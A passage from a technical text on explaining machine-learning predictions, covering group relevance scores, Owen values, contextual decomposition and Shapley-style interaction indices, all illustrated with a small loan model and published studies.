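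A simple precaution is to report each feature's removal score alongside the score it gets on its own. The gap between the two is 3 for a, 3 for b and 0 for c. A gap shows that the feature takes part in some joint effect, but not which other features are involved. Joint effects of opposite sign can also cancel and leave no gap.

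## Scoring a group of features as one unit

Group relevance is the total contribution of a set of features treated as one unit. For example, a missed payment (a) and high card use (b) together raise the loan applicant's logit by 4, and an applicant or auditor may want that single figure instead of a separate share for each feature. Group relevance includes what features contribute individually, so the 4 consists of the 1 that a adds by itself and the 3 added only when both are present.

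Most methods compare the output with and without the whole group. If G is the group and T is a set of other features that are already present, the group adds v(T with G) − v(T). Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, describe a general family of scores that average this quantity:

relevance of G = Σ_T p(T) · [ v(T with G) − v(T) ].

The weights p(T) determine which surroundings count, and much of the disagreement between methods comes down to them.

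An interaction score differs from group relevance because it subtracts the members' separate effects. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) illustrates the difference with a text that contains "bad" and "awful". Together the two words push a sentiment classifier towards "negative", so their group relevance for "positive" is below zero. Their interaction score is above zero because the second word lowers the "positive" score less than it would on its own.

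### Adding the group alone or taking it away

Tsang and colleagues' method, ArchAttribute, inserts only the group into the baseline:

φ(G) = f(x*_G + x′_rest) − f(x′),

where x* is the input and x′ the baseline. This is v(G), with all the weight on the empty set T. In the loan model, {a, b} scores 4 and short history (c) scores 1.5, which adds up to the required 5.5.

The group scores add up to the amount to explain if the groups are disjoint, cover all the features, and have no joint effects across their borders. Suppose a short history counts for more after a missed payment, so that the model becomes f = −2 + a + 3ab + 1.5c + ac. The amount to explain is now 6.5, but {a, b} still scores 4 and c still scores 1.5, so the scores fall short by 1. Tsang and colleagues restore completeness by merging interacting pairs that share a member. Here {a, b} and {a, c} merge into one group of all three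 features with a score of 6.5, which is complete but uninformative to the applicant. In their examples, they merge only the strongest pairs, three per sentence and five per chest X-ray, so the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the full amount.

Removing the group from the full input puts all the weight on the largest possible T. In the extended model, {a, b} then scores 6.5 − 1.5 = 5, because the a–c effect disappears along with a. Removing c lowers the output by 2.5, so the two removal scores add up to 7.5, which is 1 more than the full output of 6.5.

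Tsang and colleagues compared both scores with human labels, using BERT, an early transformer they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Among each method's highest and lowest 10 percent of scores, the correlation with people's ratings of phrases was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.74 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for removal. On photographs, ArchAttribute was also better at picking out the segments that belonged to the predicted object. These results are good evidence that ArchAttribute's scores look sensible to people, but weaker evidence that they describe the model better, because ArchAttribute scores each phrase by itself, as the annotators did.

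The two approaches also give different results for redundant groups. Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, studied networks with a separate input branch for each block of features. They tested a block alone by replacing the activations of all other branches with their training averages, and tested its removal by replacing only that block's activations. They measured how much information the altered output shared with the original across a whole dataset, so their scores rank blocks for a model and not for a single case.

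One dataset described tumours with three blocks of ten features. Every method ranked block 3 first. Earlier work had found that block 1 overlaps with block 3, while block 2 carries little information. Only testing each block alone distinguished block 1 from block 2. Removing a block could not show whether it was useless or whether the network also gets its information from other features.

### Groups as players in a Shapley calculation

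The Shapley value avoids choosing between the two extremes. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply its formula with groups in place of features:

φ_G = Σ_T [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T with G) − v(T) ],

where g is the number of groups, T runs over sets of the other groups, and |T| counts groups. With only two groups, this is the average of the score alone and the removal score. In the extended loan model, {a, b} gets (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 and c gets 2, which add up to 6.5.

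Scoring groups also takes much less computation. Putting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the sum by a factor of 2^45, or more than 10^13.

One could instead add up the Shapley values of the features in the group. In the extended model, a has a Shapley value of 3 and b of 1.5, so the sum is again 4.5. The two calculations agree because, when a pair has one feature inside the group and one outside, both give half of the pair's joint effect to the group. They disagree when an effect involves more features from one group than from the other. Suppose the extra effect of 1 needs all three features instead of only a and c. Summing gives each feature a third of it, so {a, b} gets two thirds, but treating the groups as players gives each group half.

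| Score of {a, b} | Original model | Extra a–c effect of 1 | Extra a–b–c effect of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Group removed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of members' Shapley values | 4 | 4.5 | 4.67 |
| Groups as players | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the original model, all four rows agree because c does not interact with the group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the last two rows agree whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on only one group, and the groups are statistically independent. The first condition is stricter than necessary, as the a–c column shows. In one of their simulations, the two scores differed substantially even though the features were independent and the groups interacted only in pairs. The difference should be zero by the halving argument, so it was probably caused by numerical error.

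Independence matters when absence is conditional, because the known features then carry information about the missing ones. For example, three columns might always hold the same value and together add 3 to the output. Any one of them determines the other two, so v is 3 for every nonempty set. Each column has a Shapley value of 1, so the values of any two sum to 2. But if two columns are scored as a group and the third is scored alone, the group and the third column each get 1.5.

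Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing, which takes longer and does not give proper Shapley values for the groups. One advantage of summing is that a group's score doesn't depend on how we divide up the other features, as it can when groups are players. With the three-way effect, for example, c scores 1.83 if a and b are separate players and 2 if they form a group. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against comparing scores from different groupings.

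### Nested groups and the Owen value

Treating a group as one player loses the scores of its members. The Owen value, which dates from 1977, keeps both the group's score and its members' scores. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a feature adds over different orders, but it allows only orders in which the members of each group are adjacent. With the groups {a, b} and {c}, this rules out the two of the six orders in which c comes between a and b. In the model with the three-way effect, a adds 1, 4, 1 and 5 in the remaining four orders, an average of 2.75, and b averages 1.75. These averages sum to 4.5, which is the group's score when it is treated as one player.

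That match holds in general. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) explains it by treating the Owen value as a two-step division, which first splits the total among the groups and then splits each group's Shapley value among its members. The paper uses this to score events in a network that changes over time, and then the features within each event.

Naudot and colleagues give an example from fraud detection, with a simple classifier and synthetic data. Three of its signals (a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN) describe a suspicious login. The Owen value first gives these signals a joint share and then divides it among them. A bank can use the joint share to see how much the login counted, and the individual shares to decide which login signal to investigate.

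Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) extends the calculation to any number of levels, so that a pixel can belong to a small patch inside a larger region. *ShapBPT* (2026) uses a tree of two-way splits that follows the content of the image. It also gives an example of how grouping reduces computation. With six features in groups of two, three and one, the Owen value of a feature in the first group takes eight differences to compute, while an ordinary Shapley value takes 32. The drawback is that the scores depend on the tree as well as on the model.

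### Contextual decomposition for text

A phrase such as "not worth the time" is a natural group, because its meaning is not the sum of its words. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition to score phrases in LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and were standard before transformers. The method removes nothing from the input. It splits every number inside the network into a part β that comes only from the phrase and a part γ that involves other words, and the β that reaches the output is the phrase's score. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, set out the rules for each kind of step:

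1. In a weighted sum, a word's contribution goes to β if the word is in the phrase and to γ if it is not. The constant k (the bias) stays separate for the moment.
2. In a product (β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂), only β₁β₂ counts as the phrase's own. Every term that contains a γ goes to γ.
3. For an activation function σ, the new β is the average effect of the phrase with and without the other words: ½[σ(β + γ + k) − σ(γ + k)] + ½[σ(β + k) − σ(k)].

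The loan network can stand in for a text, with {a, b} as the phrase. For the unit max(0, a + b − 1), β is 2, γ is 0 and k is −1, so the new β is 1. The output layer multiplies it by 3 and adds the direct effect of a, which gives 4. If a second unit, max(0, a + c − 1), produces the extra a–c effect, its β and γ are both 1, the third rule gives ½, and the phrase scores 4.5. If the network instead multiplied a by c, as the gates of an LSTM do, the second rule would assign the whole effect to γ and the phrase would score 4. As with relevance propagation, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

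Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on Yelp reviews. In "used to be my favorite", the older methods they tried scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative because the phrase around it is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Its advantage was less clear for single words. On film reviews, its word scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a linear model, compared with 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, its correlation was 0.52, and the best other method's was 0.56.

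Singh and colleagues introduced a hierarchical version, agglomerative contextual decomposition, in 2019. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the method as starting with single words and using the scores of clusters to merge them into longer phrases. The resulting tree shows where a score changes sign, for example where "not" joins "interesting".

Jin and colleagues object that neither version scores a phrase independently of its context. The third rule uses the γ of the particular sentence, and the hierarchical version divides each bias between β and γ in proportion to their sizes. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the words next to the phrase with words sampled from a language model, measures how much the output changes when the phrase is masked, and averages this change over many such replacements. A second method applies the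 same averaging inside the network, at each activation function. In Tsang and colleagues' comparison on BERT, the two methods' scores had correlations of 0.79 and 0.74 with the human phrase ratings, both lower than ArchAttribute's.

Whether context should affect a group's score depends on the question. A score for how a model treats "not interesting" in general should average over contexts, but an explanation of why the model rejected one review should keep that review's other words, since they were part of the decision.

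### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest two ways to form groups. The first groups features of the same type or origin, such as those describing a house's location. In their car insurance example, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) predicts whether a customer has had a claim, and the 23 features fall into personal information, track record and car information. For a father with ten penalty points whose licence had been revoked, the track record raised the prediction most. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction and the track record raised it. The three scores are easy to read, but they don't show whether the doctor's age, his job or having no children at home lowered the prediction.

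The second way to form groups is to put correlated features together. Single-feature Shapley values can spread a joint contribution so thinly over these features that each looks unimportant. Replacing their values together also avoids creating many impossible records. But correlated features don't always affect the output in the same way. If one adds 3 to the logit and another subtracts 3, the group scores 0 and looks irrelevant.

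For photographs, the usual groups are segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. Tsang and colleagues obtained theirs from standard segmentation software. When data come from several instruments or institutions, each source can be a group. Jullum and colleagues point out that a categorical feature the model receives as several yes/no columns should nearly always be treated as one group, because people rarely want a separate score for each column. Programs can also search for groups, and some networks learn them during training.

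Naudot and colleagues advise grouping features only when people would naturally interpret or remove them together. Jullum and colleagues add that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can help. But the groups should be chosen before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise a lender could pick the grouping that best hides an awkward feature.

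### Groups that overlap or leave features out

In biology, the natural groups are often gene sets, such as all the genes involved in one chemical process. A gene can belong to several sets or to none, so simply adding up scores counts some genes twice and misses others. The group rescale rule in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* deals with this in three steps:

1. Put every feature that belongs to no group into an extra one, the residual group.
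2. Add up the single-feature scores in each group.
3. Multiply each group's sum by the same ratio, the total of all feature scores divided by the total of all group sums.

The published equation appears to have this ratio upside down, since only the form given here makes the group scores add up to the original total. In the original loan model, where the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the overlapping groups {a, b} and {b, c} sum to 4 and 3. The ratio is 5.5/7, so the scores become 3.14 and 2.36. If {a, b} were the only group, c would go into the residual group, and the scores would be 4 and 1.5.

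The rule restores the total, but it lowers the score of {a, b} from 4 to 3.14 only because someone defined a second group that shares a member with it. The ratio also becomes unstable when positive and negative group sums nearly cancel, because its denominator is then close to zero.

The paper applies the rule to two networks that take gene activity as input, one predicting Alzheimer's disease and the other the stage of breast tumours. For Alzheimer's, the important sets included the citric acid cycle, which cells use to release energy, and the metabolism of purines, which are building blocks of DNA. For breast cancer, they included purine metabolism again and the system that breaks down unwanted proteins. Earlier studies had linked all of these to the diseases. This agreement makes the results plausible, but it is a lenient test because the literature on both diseases is so large that many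 other gene sets might have found support too. A large score for the residual group would show that the network relies on genes outside the chosen sets.

### Why large groups come out on top

The rescale rule doesn't correct for group size, and a larger group has more scores to add up. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its network uses data from a wrist-worn device to recognise hair pulling, skin picking and similar gestures. The study scored 4,800 numbers in an internal layer that combines the data from all the sensors, then added up the absolute values of the scores within each of six groups.

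| Group | Features | Total | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance sensors, over time | 1,536 | 12.72 | 0.00828 |
| Motion sensors, over time | 1,536 | 10.34 | 0.00673 |
| Heat sensors, over time | 1,536 | 1.68 | 0.00109 |
| Heat sensors, summary statistics | 64 | 0.79 | 0.01241 |
| Motion sensors, summary statistics | 64 | 0.73 | 0.01135 |
| Age, sex and body measurements | 64 | 0.36 | 0.00569 |

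The distance sensors rank first by total and third by average, while the heat statistics rank fourth by total and first by average. Both columns are correct; they differ because the total measures how much of the scoring falls on a group, and the average measures how concentrated it is.

Summing absolute values makes a group's score depend more on its size. If the features' scores were only random noise around zero, they would mostly cancel out in a signed sum, but the sum of their absolute values would grow in proportion to the number of features. Absolute scores also no longer satisfy completeness, and they hide whether a group was evidence for or against the predicted gesture.

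Averaging is also flawed because the result depends on how finely the data are split into columns. Replacing every column in a group with two that divide its score between them halves the group's average but leaves its total unchanged. Jenul and colleagues found a worse failure in a simulation where some groups had one or two strong features and others had up to seven weak ones that also interacted. Ranking the groups by their average single-feature score gave a correlation of −0.40 with the correct ranking, while testing each group alone or removing it reached 0.89. Taking the highest score in each group has the opposite bias, since it ignores how many useful features the group contains.

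Larger groups still have an advantage when each group is treated as a single player. If the features don't interact, a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Comparing the group with random groups of the same size, drawn from the other features, shows whether it scores higher than its size alone would suggest.

Even a score corrected for size does not measure how useful a data source is for accurate recognition. In the gesture study, the heat sensors received less than a quarter of the relevance of the motion sensors, counting both groups for each sensor. Yet a separate network trained without the distance and motion sensors recognised the individual gestures almost as well as one trained without the distance and heat sensors. Their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) were 0.470 and 0.484 respectively. A manufacturer deciding which sensor to leave out would learn more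 from retraining the network than from relevance scores.

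## Scoring what a combination adds beyond its parts

An interaction score measures what a set of features contributes beyond its smaller subsets. For example, a missed payment (a) and high card use (b) add an extra 3 to the loan applicant's logit only when both are present. Most methods agree on these scores when a model contains only pairwise effects, but they disagree when an effect requires three or more features, because a list of scores that stops at pairs has no entry for that effect.

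### The discrete derivative and the Möbius coefficient

Most interaction scores start from the discrete derivative. For features i and j, and a set T of other features that are already present, it is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This is the change in i's contribution when j joins. For a and b with nothing else present, it is 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 3. With short history (c) present, it is 5.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 + 1.5, which is again 3, because the length of the history doesn't affect how the other two combine. For a larger set S, the formula becomes a sum over all subsets L of S, with alternating signs:

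Δ_S(T) = Σ_L (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T with L).

When T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient m(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend. The loan model has seven of them:

- m(a) = 1, m(b) = 0 and m(c) = 1.5
- m(ab) = 4 − 1 − 0 = 3
- m(ac) = 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0 and m(bc) = 1.5 − 0 − 1.5 = 0
- m(abc) = 5.5 − 4 − 2.5 − 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 0

These match the coefficients in the model's formula, a + 3ab + 1.5c, because the baseline applicant has a zero for every feature. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S gives v(S), so the list contains all the information in the value function.

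The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the features in it, so a scores 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to this equal split. Their example is a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history, whose score would improve if both changed. They argue that the account should get the larger share if the joint gain starts only once the applicant has one. Their method moves each feature to its new value in small steps and tracks which feature's steps make the joint effect grow. On a German credit dataset, this changed the ranking of the features in 12.3 percent of cases. The method would change nothing for a and b in the loan model. Both are yes/no features, which have no intermediate values, and blending the outputs at the two endpoints, as Belahcen and Mussard do for categories, again splits the joint coefficient of 3 into 1.5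 each.

Möbius coefficients also make single-feature scores easier to compare between people. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) plots the scores of age in an income classifier against age. The Shapley values scatter because each one includes shares of effects that depend on the person's other features. The Möbius coefficients form a single curve because each one depends only on the person's age.

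The drawback is that ten features have 1,023 coefficients, and a simple rule can make all of them nonzero. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of ten features is present. Each single feature has a coefficient of 1, each of the 45 pairs has −1, each of the 120 triples has 1, and so on up to the full set. The coefficients add up to 1, but the rule is hard to guess from the list.

### Reading the sign

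Muschalik and colleagues read a positive discrete derivative as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. For example, when missed payments and high card use always occurred together, conditional absence gave the pair a derivative of −2, which indicates redundancy.

That reading works for features that raise the output but reverses for features that lower it. Suppose an applicant has no missed payment and low card use. Compared with the half-and-half population, in which half the people have each feature, the clean payment record changes the logit by −1.25, the low card use by −0.75, and the two together by −1.25. The interaction is −1.25 + 1.25 + 0.75 = +0.75, even though the two features are redundant. Card use makes no difference without a missed payment, so low card use adds nothing to the clean record.

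A negative score can also occur because one feature switches another off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two cases with identical scores. In both cases, two features are high for half the population, and the output is 0 or 1.

| Rule and case | Nothing known | First known | Second known | Both known | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if either is high; both are | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |
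| Output 1 if both are high; only the first is | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the top row, either feature would have been enough. In the bottom row, the first feature has no effect because the second is low. To tell such cases apart, Oh computes three averages over a sample of background records:

- A, the effect of adding only this feature to the background record
- B, the effect of this feature when all the others have the applicant's values, which is its removal score
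- C, the effect of all the other features without this one

The difference B − A is the feature's interaction with everything else. Oh then assigns the first label that fits. A feature is "inactive" if A and B are both negligible, "standalone" if they are about equal, "reversed" if they have opposite signs, and "amplified" if B is larger in size than A. In the remaining cases, the other features weaken the effect, and the feature is "redundant" if C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of B − A, because the others then make up for much of what was lost. Otherwise it is "gated". In both rows of the table, A is 0.25 and B is 0 for the first feature. C is 0.25 in the top row, which makes the feature "redundant", and −0.25 in the bottom row, which makes it "gated".

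For the original loan applicant and the clean baseline, a and b are amplified and c is standalone. An applicant with high card use, a short history and no missed payment illustrates gating. Against the half-and-half population, high card use has A = 0.75, B = 0 and C = −0.5.

The rule for C has a weakness because C includes features that have nothing to do with the interaction. If a short history added 4 to the logit instead of 1.5, C would be 0.75 and the label would change to "redundant", although history and card use are unrelated in this model.

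Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to data from known rules. Labels based only on the size and sign of Shapley interaction scores never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. The full set of labeling rules correctly identified 74 percent of the redundant cases and 76 percent of the gated ones. These rules worked about as well when Oh computed the three quantities from Shapley interaction scores, so the improvement comes mainly from using C. On real data, about half of the feature pairs with nearly equal Shapley values received different labels.

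### Stopping at pairs

Few people will read a list of scores for triples and quadruples of features, so most methods report scores only up to a chosen order k. They must then include the higher-order contributions in the reported scores, or the scores no longer add up to the output. Four indices handle these contributions differently.

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages the discrete derivative over all surroundings:

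I(S) = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S(T).

The weights come from treating S as one player, putting it in a random order with the other features, and taking the derivative at the set of features before it. The index follows a recursive rule in which the score of a pair i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For single features, the index equals the Shapley value. Those values already add up to the full output, so adding pair scores breaks completeness.

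Bordt and von Luxburg restore completeness with a k-order form that they call n-Shapley values. It keeps the Shapley interaction index for sets of size k and corrects the smaller sets. For k = 2, each single feature gives up half of every pair score it takes part in:

score of i = φ_i − ½ · Σ_j I(ij),

where φ_i is the Shapley value. Each further order adds another correction, which is the sum of the new top-order scores involving the set, multiplied by one of the Bernoulli numbers −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. The form runs from the Shapley values at k = 1 to the Möbius coefficients at k = n.

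Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, took a different approach. Below order k, each set gets its Möbius coefficient. At order k, it gets

(k/n) · Σ_T Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

which is the average derivative at the features that come before every member of S in a random order. The guiding property is that no effect of a larger set may reach a set smaller than k. The sets of size k absorb all of it.

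Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extended the regression behind Kernel SHAP. Their Faithful Shapley index chooses scores E(L) for all sets L of at most k features so as to minimise

Σ_S π(S) · [ v(S) − Σ_L E(L) ]²,

where L runs over the subsets of S with at most k members. The weights π(S) are the same as in Kernel SHAP, and the fit has to be exact for the full set and the empty set. Here the guiding property is faithfulness, which means that the scores should predict the model's output for every set of features as closely as possible.

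In the loan model, the last three indices all give 1, 0 and 1.5 to the single features, 3 to the a–b pair and 0 to the other pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the three indices agree for any model with no effects of order higher than k.

### A three-way AND

The indices give different scores for a model that adds 6 to the output only if all three features are present. The discrete derivative of any pair is 0 when the third feature is absent and 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 when it is present.

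The Shapley interaction index gives a weight of one half to each case, with the third feature present or absent, so each pair scores 3. Each feature has a Shapley value of 2, and the k-order form subtracts half the scores of the two pairs that contain the feature, which leaves 2 − ½ · (3 + 3) = −1. In the Shapley-Taylor index, each pair scores 2 because the third feature comes before both members of the pair in one third of the orders. The regression of Tsai and colleagues gives each pair 3 and each feature −1.

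| Method | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple | Sum (target 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | none | none | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 2 | 3 | none | 15 |
| k-order form, k = 2 | −1 | 3 | none | 6 |
| Faithful Shapley, k = 2 | −1 | 3 | none | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 2 | none | 6 |
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Setting k = 3 corrects the k-order form's scores. Each pair drops to 3 − 6/2 = 0, each single feature rises to −1 + 6/6 = 0, and the triple gets 6.

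The scores of −1 are hard to defend to an applicant because they suggest that a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, although adding it never lowers this model's output. Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar complaint about a model in which each of three features adds 1 by itself and all three together add a further c. The corrected single scores turn negative once c exceeds 6. (They print the score as 1 − c/3, which would make the threshold 3, but the correct value is 1 − c/6.) The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature a single score of 1 for any c.

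The argument for scores of −1 and 3 is that they fit the model better. They predict −1 for a single feature and −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 for a pair. The true output is 0 in both cases, so each prediction is off by 1. The Shapley-Taylor scores are exactly right for single features but predict 2 for every pair, so their total squared error is 12, compared with 6 for the other two methods.

The k-order form and Faithful Shapley give the same result here only because there are three features. For an AND of four features worth 6, the k-order form gives each pair 2 and each single feature −1.5, while Faithful Shapley gives 1.8 and −1.2.

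Tsai and colleagues use an example to argue against Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faithful Shapley gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and so has to give each pair +0.1 to reach the correct total. A reader would conclude from these scores that working together helps, even though each pair loses output through friction. If the loss per pair is 0.2, the team of eleven produces nothing overall, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0.

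Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. A pair's derivative is 1 without the third feature and −1 with it, and the Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unacceptable for a rule that depends entirely on combinations, and their index gives each pair 1/3.

The choice of index depends on what the single-feature scores should mean. In the Shapley-Taylor index, a single score is the effect of adding that feature alone to the baseline, which is easy to state and can be checked with one run of the model. Faithful Shapley is better for predicting what the model would do with some of the features missing, but its single scores make sense only together with the pair scores. Before using any of these indices, it helps to add up the Möbius coefficients of the single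 features and pairs and compare the sum with the total. In the loan model, they account for all 5.5. In the three-way AND, they account for none of the 6, so any list that stops at pairs will mislead. A match is encouraging but not conclusive, because higher-order effects of opposite sign can cancel.

### Integrated Hessians

The score that Integrated Gradients gives to feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply the method a second time and ask how much feature j contributed to that score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, call the result Integrated Hessians. For two different features, it is

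Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes with the other. A feature's main effect is its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions, so all the main effects and interactions add up to the output difference.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is 0, the same as for the all-off baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives both features 0. Integrated Hessians gives two positive main effects and a negative interaction that cancels them. They also compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". A transformer classifies the sentence as positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network classifies it as negative, and its main interactions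 are negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network.

In the loan model, if the network computes the joint term as the product 3ab, the second derivative is 3 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/4. Each direction, a to b and b to a, therefore scores 0.75, and the pair gets 1.5 of its 3. The other 1.5 stays in the main effects, where high card use scores 0.75 although it does nothing by itself. If the network instead computes the joint term with a ReLU, as 3 · max(0, a + b − 1), the score in each direction approaches 3 · ln(2)/4, or about 0.52, as the smooth curve approaches the ReLU, and the pair gets about 1.04. The pair scores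 differ even though the two networks give the same output for every possible applicant and the same single scores under Integrated Gradients.

### Meta-attributions and the leak into single scores

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) calls this problem leakage. It affects any method that applies an attribution method to its own output, including a Shapley value of Shapley values, because the second application varies both features together. When *a* moves from the baseline to its actual value, the joint effect of *a* and *b* also grows, and part of that growth counts as *a*'s own effect.

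Their remedy is to keep feature i at its actual value and vary only the others. The score of i then depends on which other features are present. If this score is treated as the payoff of a game among those features, the Shapley value of j is the meta-attribution from j to i. The main effect of i is its score when no other feature is present. In the loan model, the missed payment (a) has a Shapley value of 1 when it is the only feature present and 2.5 when high card use (b) is also present, so the meta-attribution from b to a is 1.5. The meta-attribution from a to b is also 1.5.

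| Method | a | b | c | a–b pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Integrated Hessians, joint term as a product | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Integrated Hessians, smoothed ReLU network | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 5.5 |
| Meta-attributions of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 (1.5 each way) | 5.5 |

Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for Shapley values, the two directions always add up to the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair. A three-way AND worth 6 therefore still gives each pair a score of 2, and removing the leak does not show that the effect needs all three features.

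The two directions can differ for other methods. In a model that contains the product x₁x₂², Integrated Gradients assigns one third of the joint effect to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, and the meta-attributions reproduce this division. They also reproduce the underlying method's faults. Gradient times input gives the missed payment a score of 4 when high card use is present and 1 when it is absent, so the meta-attribution is 3 in each direction. This counts the joint effect twice, and the total is again 8.5 instead of 5.5.

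The approach's main advantage is that it works with almost any existing method, including AttnLRP for transformers. Baniecki and colleagues tested it on networks that match images with text. They used grids of four pictures and measured how much of the interaction between words and image patches fell on the correct picture. When the text named all four objects, the share was 90 percent for the meta-attributions of one attention-based method. It was 25 percent for the original method, the same as chance, but that method doesn't score pairs, so it is a weak baseline. Two existing methods that do score pairs reached 79 and 86 percent. For language models, the evidence is a small set of prompts with hand-labelled word pairs, and Baniecki and colleagues call that part qualitative.

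### Relevance propagation for pairs and sequences

Relevance propagation also has versions that score combinations of features. Eberle and colleagues published BiLRP, a version for pairs of features, in 2022 to explain why a network gives two images a high similarity score. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the score.

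For each entry, BiLRP propagates relevance back to the pixels of each image separately. It then multiplies the scores for every pair of pixels, one from each image, and adds up the products over all entries. Suppose an entry is 2 for the first image and 3 for the second, so it contributes 6 to the similarity. If a pixel in the first image accounts for 1 of the 2 and a pixel in the second accounts for all of the 3, the pair gets 1 × 3 = 3 from this entry. When the propagation conserves relevance, the pair scores add up to the similarity.

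*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also describes GNN-LRP, which scores sequences of features. It was designed for graph networks, where each layer passes information between connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. A sequence follows one path that information can take from the input to the output, and the scores of all sequences add up to the prediction. Order matters in these sequences, unlike in the sets that the Shapley indices use. Adding up the scores of all sequences that visit exactly the features in a set gives a score for that set.

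Schnake and colleagues point out that a pair score from propagation can represent the similarity of two pixels, the relevance of a connection in a graph, or the joint contribution of two features, depending on the method. Only some of these scores subtract what each feature does alone, so they do not always mean the same thing as interaction scores.

### Scores for logical formulas

Schnake and colleagues use such scores to answer questions that contain "and", "or" and "not". They first divide the output into one term for each set of features, either by propagating relevance or by removing features. The Möbius coefficients are one such division. The relevance of a logical formula is the sum of the terms for all the feature sets that make it true.

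For the loan applicant, the sets that contain both a and b are ab and abc, so "a and b" scores 3 + 0 = 3. The sets that contain a without b are a and ac, so "a and not b" scores 1. The formula "b and not a" scores 0, so high card use matters only in combination. The formula "a" covers every set that contains a and scores 4, the same as the removal score. The formula "a or b" also scores 4.

The score for "a and not b" is the part of the missed payment's contribution that does not depend on card use. The expression doesn't describe this applicant, who does have high card use, or a change they could make.

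On the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary relevance propagation gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The formula "not and bad" also scored high, but each word without the other scored low, so almost all of their relevance came from the combination. In a network that recognises facial expressions, by contrast, the mouth without the eyes contributed more than the two together.

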